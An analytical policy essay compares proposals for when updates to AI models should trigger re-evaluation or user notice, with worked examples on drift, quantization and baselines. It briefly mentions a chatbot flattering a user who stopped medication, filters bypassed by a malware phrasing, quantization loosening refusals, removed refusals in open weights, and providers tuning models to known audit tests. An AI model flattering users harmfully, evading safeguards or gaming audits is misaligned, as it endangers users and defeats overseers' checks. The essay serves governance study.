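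OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as a new model, so nobody had to decide whether it was "substantially modified", but the dispute still bears on that phrase. A company that writes its own test knows what it meant, while outsiders have only the published words. Depending on whose reading is correct, either the group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise it never made, or OpenAI reinterpreted its promise when it became inconvenient. A court could read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. That would give developers a good reason to define their triggers precisely, though perhaps also a reason to promise less.

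### What version policies promise

Customers mostly depend on promises about how long a version will stay available and whether the provider can change it. These promises are more precise than the safety triggers.

| Provider | Fixed versions | Aliases | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, but none listed for `chat-latest` | `chat-latest` follows ChatGPT's current model | Six months before retiring a generally available model |
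| Anthropic | The same weights for as long as the identifier is available | Aliases "update over time" | At least 60 days before retirement |
| Google | Versioned names, although it redirected a dated preview in 2025 | An alias "always points to the latest stable model" | Two weeks by email before a breaking change behind an alias |

None of these policies guarantees a model's behaviour, and even Anthropic's covers only the weights. Abraham and Bucknall call this general problem "pinned identifiers without behavioral guarantees". A customer can make a model's answers more repeatable by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, the number that starts the random process, but this only reduces variation within one version. The provider can still change or retire that version.

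A provider could at least promise notice of any change to the filters, with test results from before and after. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied already publish safety comparisons between versions, so they have some of the necessary tests and could run them when they change the software around a fixed snapshot.

The notice period before a model is retired may also be too short for testing its replacement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so a hospital that needs 90 days to validate a new model might have to start before the notice arrives. To do that, it would have to begin testing each successor on release, including some it never uses.

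Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore rerun an old model years later to check whether an update caused a problem, but customers and auditors could do so only if Anthropic gave them access.

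## Proposed thresholds for AI model updates

Developers' safety policies mostly let the developer decide whether an update is "significant". Four proposals would limit that discretion. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay on the Future Society's research, sorts updates by what they add to a model. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty. Ferrario and Hatherley would measure how far a system has moved from the version first deployed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US government agencies follow new procedures when an update changes the rule the agency applies in practice.

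| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | New capabilities, features or platforms | Comprehensive risk assessment | Left open |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Shift in capabilities or refusals | Full re-evaluation | Providers, under thresholds negotiated with regulators |
| | Drift in behaviour | Updated documentation | The same |
| | Change to a listed component | Log entry within a fixed period | The same |
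| Ferrario and Hatherley | Measured distance from the deployed version | Notice suited to each user's role | Provider and deployer, with documented reasons |
| Caputo | Significant effect on outcomes, reasoning or the people affected | Updated file, notice and explanation, sometimes rulemaking | The agency, subject to auditors and courts |

None of these proposals contains a number that a regulator could adopt. Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative but don't state what they are. The only cut-offs in Ferrario and Hatherley's paper, accuracy of 0.68 and 0.9, come from a toy example.

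### How many updates the tiers would catch

The Future Society's researchers sorted changelog entries from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in EU rules. They considered that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, because of factors such as new features, better capabilities or wider deployment. This figure reflects potential risk, since the researchers classified published descriptions and did not look for harm in the updated models.

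Neither 61.1% nor 4.8%, the share of updates that focused on safety, matches a whole number out of 143. For example, 87 updates would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The researchers may have used a different total, perhaps because some changelogs contained several updates. The essay doesn't explain how they assigned updates to types or whether a second person checked the results.

Under the proposed tiers, developers would do a comprehensive risk assessment for any update that expands capabilities, adds a feature or takes a model to a new platform. They could do a simpler assessment, or none, for minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools. Policymakers would encourage safety updates.

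The top tier closely matches the description of the 61.1%. If the two are the same, the five developers would have had to complete roughly 87 comprehensive assessments in 16 months, or slightly more than one per developer per month. Anthropic found even three months between assessments too short.

Some of those assessments would be hard to justify. The essay's examples for the top tier include longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Web search exposes a model to text that strangers wrote, which is a good reason for new tests. The iPhone launch gave more people access to a model without changing it, so repeating every capability test would have been mostly wasted effort. The "targeted" reassessment that the essay describes for modified aircraft and medical devices would be a better standard for the top tier.

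### Measuring the distance from the deployed version

Ferrario and Hatherley begin with a *trustworthiness profile*, which lists the qualities a system needs for its intended use and how to measure each one. A profile might cover accuracy, stability across groups of patients, and how well human oversight works. The provider writes it before release, as part of the conformity assessment.

Measurements place the system in one of several levels. If an update moves it to a different level, the provider has to escalate, for example by reassessing the system or restoring the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer sharp boundaries between levels because small fluctuations within a level then have no consequences. A system near a boundary would still cross it repeatedly, so the provider would need a margin or a confirmatory test there.

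Most updates don't change the level, and the disclosure rule is for these:

disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment and m(tᵢ) is the set after update i. Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

Their example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide what to do with patients who may have had a stroke. It reads brain scans and clinical data and recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. After eight months, new scanner firmware changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch more often than before.

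Suppose accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, false alarms fall from 8% to 7%, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 30% to 36%. These figures are illustrative. The distance is:

1 + 1 + 6 = 8 percentage points

With a threshold of 5, the hospital's doctors get notice. If the provider had left the transfer rate out of the profile, the distance would be 2 and the doctors would not be notified. The choice of measures therefore matters at least as much as the threshold. A long list of measures can also trigger notice when nothing important has changed, because 20 measures that each fluctuate by half a point add up to 10. Separate limits for the most important measures would avoid this.

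The threshold depends on the system and its setting and is the same for every user, but the form of the notice differs by user. A doctor would see a short banner in the triage software, such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Tapping it would show which recommendations changed and in which direction. Hospital managers would get a structured summary, and auditors a full technical record.

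This is Ferrario and Hatherley's answer to the objection that notices will overwhelm people, and it is a good one for a hospital that uses dozens of AI systems. The objection is weaker for a business that relies on one developer. Five developers published 143 updates in 16 months, an average of fewer than two a month each, although that count leaves out changes they never published.

Notice would also help establish responsibility. In the example, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update follows a recommendation to monitor an elderly patient, who then deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at deployment. The proposed rule would create a record of who received the notice, or of the provider's decision that the update didn't require one. Hospitals should be careful with such records,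 because they could make it too easy to blame a doctor who dismissed a banner during an emergency and so acknowledged the update without necessarily understanding it.

### When an update amends a rule

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Before an agency adopts or amends many kinds of binding rules, it must publish a proposal and consider public comments. An agency could avoid this process, perhaps unintentionally, by updating the model that applies a rule instead of amending the rule.

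Caputo gives the example of a model for disability claims that relied heavily on work history before retraining and now relies on medical evidence. The approval rate may be the same, but an applicant who spent weeks documenting past jobs has prepared the wrong case, and nobody announced that the standard had changed.

Four factors would guide the decision on whether an update is material:

- *Outcomes*: whether approval rates, or their distribution across protected groups, change by more than a threshold set in advance.
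- *Reasoning*: whether different facts now drive the decisions.
- *Population*: whether some group does worse even though overall accuracy improves.
- *Architecture*: whether the agency has replaced the model's basic structure instead of retraining it.

Caputo suggests detecting a change in reasoning by running the same test cases before and after an update and comparing the model's internal activity. Almost any retraining will alter that activity, so an agency would have to determine which differences matter. A simpler check would be to remove the work history from some test cases and see whether the decisions change.

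After a material update, the agency would revise its "Model and System Dossier", a file on the system's purpose, data, testing and versions. It would also give notice and explain the expected effects. It would record smaller updates only in the file's change log. Caputo describes these duties as lighter than full notice and comment, but argues that an update materially altering the standard amends the rule in fact and should go through the ordinary amendment process.

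Rulemaking takes far more time and work than notice. A recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and drew 700,000 comments to change one number. Agencies could not maintain a model at that pace. They would have a strong incentive to classify updates as material enough for notice but not for rulemaking, and Caputo's factors don't clearly separate the two.

A 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, is another obstacle. It bars courts from requiring notice and comment beyond what the statute requires when an agency changes an interpretive rule, which explains how the agency understands existing law. Caputo replies that the trigger depends on whether the operative standard has changed, not on the update itself. This is persuasive if the model applies a rule that went through public comment, but less so if it applies patterns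 learned from old case files, since the agency may never have written those patterns down as a rule.

The agency would make the first decision on whether a model update is material. Its own audit unit, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could check its work. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set auditing standards, but a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

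A vendor may object that the relevant information is a trade secret. Caputo proposes a protective order, under which the vendor shows the material to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts, without publishing it. A system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't be deciding people's rights. A protective order works once there is a lawsuit, but people can't sue over an update they don't know about. Agencies would need contracts that require vendors to announce updates, as well as the audit rights Caputo recommends. An announcement can be fairly harmless to the vendor, since it can give the date and the component changed without revealing how the component works.

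Caputo accepts that the whole scheme depends on the cost of auditing, and that the dossier will just add more paperwork if that cost rises as fast as AI systems become more complex.

### Three updates under the four proposals

Suppose a provider makes three updates. It retrains a safety classifier on the day it discovers a phrasing that gets malware requests past the filter. It makes its chatbot warmer and more agreeable, with no change in benchmark scores. It replaces a model with a quantized version that costs less to run and has nearly the same average scores. The table applies the proposals to these updates, assuming, for Caputo's proposal, that a government agency uses the system.

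| Proposal | Classifier patch | Personality change | Quantized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Encouraged | Probably a simple assessment or none | Probably a simple assessment or none |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Log entry, plus re-evaluation if refusals change significantly | Updated documentation if measured drift is large enough | Nothing unless tests detect a large enough change |
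| Ferrario and Hatherley | Notice if the profile moves far enough | Notice if the profile measures agreeableness | Notice if the profile moves far enough |
| Caputo | Change log, unless decisions are affected | Notice if decisions change significantly | Notice if decisions change significantly |

Abraham and Bucknall would let the provider release the *classifier patch* before logging it, as long as the log entry is made within a fixed period. However, they would require a full re-evaluation after any significant change in refusals, in either direction, so a very effective patch could trigger a re-evaluation that a less effective one would not. Ferrario and Hatherley note that a distance measure can penalise declines more than improvements, and the same adjustment would help here.

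An outright exemption for safety updates would go too far, because these updates can also cause harm. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers, which The Future Society's essay cites as a warning about updates in general, was an update to security software. A patched filter can cause less obvious harm by blocking legitimate requests. If a service handles a million legitimate requests a day, and the patch raises the share it wrongly blocks from 0.1% to 0.3%, 2,000 more will fail every day. The provider should still release the patch at once, but it should test for wrongly blocked requests soon afterwards and tell customers.

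The proposals differ most on changes to a model's personality. The Future Society's essay treats the GPT-4o update as a warning, citing a CNN report that ChatGPT told a user it was proud of them after they said they had stopped taking their medication. The proposed tiers could let the same update through with little or no assessment, because greater agreeableness is not obviously a new capability, feature or platform. The essay also recommends monitoring how updates affect behaviour, which might catch the problem after release.

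Abraham and Bucknall's proposal would be more likely to catch it. One of their measures of drift compares the model's answers to the same prompts before and after the update, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This measure could respond more to a cheerful tone than to a dangerous tendency to approve of stopping medication, because the tone might noticeably shift thousands of answers while the tendency might affect only a few. If the drift crossed the threshold, the provider would have to update its documentation, but it would have to re-evaluate the model only if the change also met the capability trigger.

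Under Caputo's proposal, the warmer tone alone would hardly matter, but the agency would have to give notice if the model also became more likely to accept what claimants wrote and approvals rose as a result.

For the *quantized version*, averages can be badly misleading. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization generally weakens safety but can make a model refuse either more or less. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 320 harmful prompts after quantizing the cache, where a model stores results from earlier text to avoid recomputing them. (This is separate from quantizing the weights.) With the cache at 4-bit precision, Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, refused 38.4% of the prompts, up from 37.5%, which made it look marginally safer.

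But the model now complied with 15.8% of the prompts it had previously refused. The percentages imply that it had refused 120 prompts and now complied with 19 of those, while refusing 22 others for the first time:

120 − 19 + 22 = 123 refusals

A trigger based on the overall refusal rate would register a change of less than one point, even though 41 of the 320 outcomes changed. But after 4-bit quantization, Google's Gemma-2-9B complied with only 0.4% of the prompts it had previously refused, so a rule that treated all 4-bit quantization as dangerous would also be wrong.

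*RADE* (2026) offers a suitable statistic, the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. For Mixtral, this share would be 41/320, or 12.8%, without adjusting for ordinary variation between answers. The statistic doesn't show whether answers got worse when both versions answered, so it would miss most of the personality change.

Abraham and Bucknall's component list includes classifiers, system prompts and the computing budget for each answer, but not quantization, which they class as a change to the model. A provider could therefore quantize a model without making a log entry if its tests didn't detect much difference. Adding numerical precision, which Together AI already publishes, to the list would close this gap with little extra work.

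### Small updates that add up

Suppose a rule requires review when an update changes the rate of a tested behaviour by more than 2 percentage points. A chatbot endorses users' factual mistakes in 10% of test conversations, and each of five updates adds 1.5 points, bringing the rate to 17.5%. The table shows the result under three baselines, assuming that a version becomes the new "last assessed version" once it passes review.

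| Update | Change from previous version | Change from last assessed version | Change from deployed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0, review | 3.0, review |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5, review |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0, review | 6.0, review |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5, review |

If the provider compares each version only with the one before, behaviour shifts by 7.5 points without a review. *RADE*'s statistic has this weakness because it compares consecutive versions. Abraham and Bucknall define their triggers by what "a change" produces and don't specify a baseline, so a provider could apply them to consecutive versions too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a better baseline for models that companies use internally. The more a model's capabilities have advanced since the last risk report, the more comprehensive the next report would have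 to be.

Testing against an older baseline also takes fewer prompts, because accumulated changes are larger and easier to detect. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, a tester needs about 6,700 prompts per version to detect a rise from 10% to 11.5%, about 1,800 to detect a rise to 13%, and about 330 to detect a rise to 17.5%. A provider that tests each small update separately may, in good faith, find no significant change each time.

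If the baseline resets after each review, a reviewer may approve every 3-point decline as tolerable. After twenty updates, the chatbot would endorse 40% of mistakes, and the reviewer would have given ten approvals. Ferrario and Hatherley's levels would prevent this by providing a fixed outer limit.

Their disclosure rule always measures change from the deployed version, which suits gradual drift but can produce the wrong notices. In the table, updates 2 to 5 would all require notice, and so would a sixth that changed almost nothing, because the model would still be far from the deployed version. The rule can also miss a notice that users need, which is worse. Suppose the hospital tells its doctors that the stroke system now transfers more patients over 75, and a month later the provider restores the original model. The distance from the deployed version is then zero, so nobody has to tell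 the doctors, who go on allowing for a tendency that no longer exists. Notice to users should depend on the change since they last received notice, while re-evaluation should depend on the change since the last assessment.

### Tuning to a known test

Any numerical threshold gives a provider a reason to improve the number instead of the model's behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this Goodhart's law, the tendency to optimise for a metric once it becomes a compliance target. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) warns that providers can manipulate fairness metrics if they can anticipate an auditor's tests.

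Suppose a regulator publishes 500 questions to test for flattery, and a provider trains its model on them. Failures on those questions fall from 10% to 2%, so the official score improves, but failures on questions the model hasn't seen rise from 10% to 16%. The provider may not have cheated deliberately, because published questions easily end up in training data. Testing the old and new versions on about 500 hidden questions would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

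Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but concede that neither would eliminate the problem. An outsider who tests through the provider's API reveals the questions to the provider, so each private set is safest when used for only one round of testing, preferably through an ordinary customer account.

New questions make the baseline harder to maintain because scores on different years' questions can't be compared directly. The tester has to run both the updated model and the last assessed version on the new set, which is possible only if the provider keeps the older version available. *RADE* recommends using a permanent set alongside a fresh one, a sensible compromise that lets testers follow the trend on the permanent set and use the fresh one to check whether the provider has merely fitted the model to the permanent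 questions.

A provider that helps design the measure can game it more easily. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal, it could leave out a quality it expects to get worse, or set the threshold just above the change it is planning. They would require the provider to document its reasons for these choices, but this helps only if somebody with the power to object reads them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that a system should have to pass on each quality separately, so that high accuracy can't make up for poor human control, and that every score should come with logs or other evidence. Both requirements would make gaming harder. Abraham and Bucknall's component log is still the better protection for a quality that nobody had thought to measure.

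### Models that other people change

A developer that releases a model's weights can't give notice of changes others later make to them. Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers for providers that control the service and leave open-weight models to future work. The Future Society's essay suggests that a company that fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools should take over part of the responsibility for managing risk if its changes create any. The EU's one-third compute guideline would seldom shift responsibility in this way, because most fine-tuning uses far too little computing power to reach it.

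The simplest solution would be to make whoever serves the model to other people responsible for giving notice. A host that quantizes an open-weight model, for example, knows the date and the precision, and has its customers' contact details. The original developer could help by publishing test results for the exact weights it released, which would give others a baseline.

The remaining case is people who publish altered weights without running a service. Somebody might remove a model's refusals and upload the result, which thousands of people could then download and run on their own computers. The uploader has no customers to notify, and each user already knows that the model has changed. The people at risk are those the users might try it on, and no notice rule would inform them.
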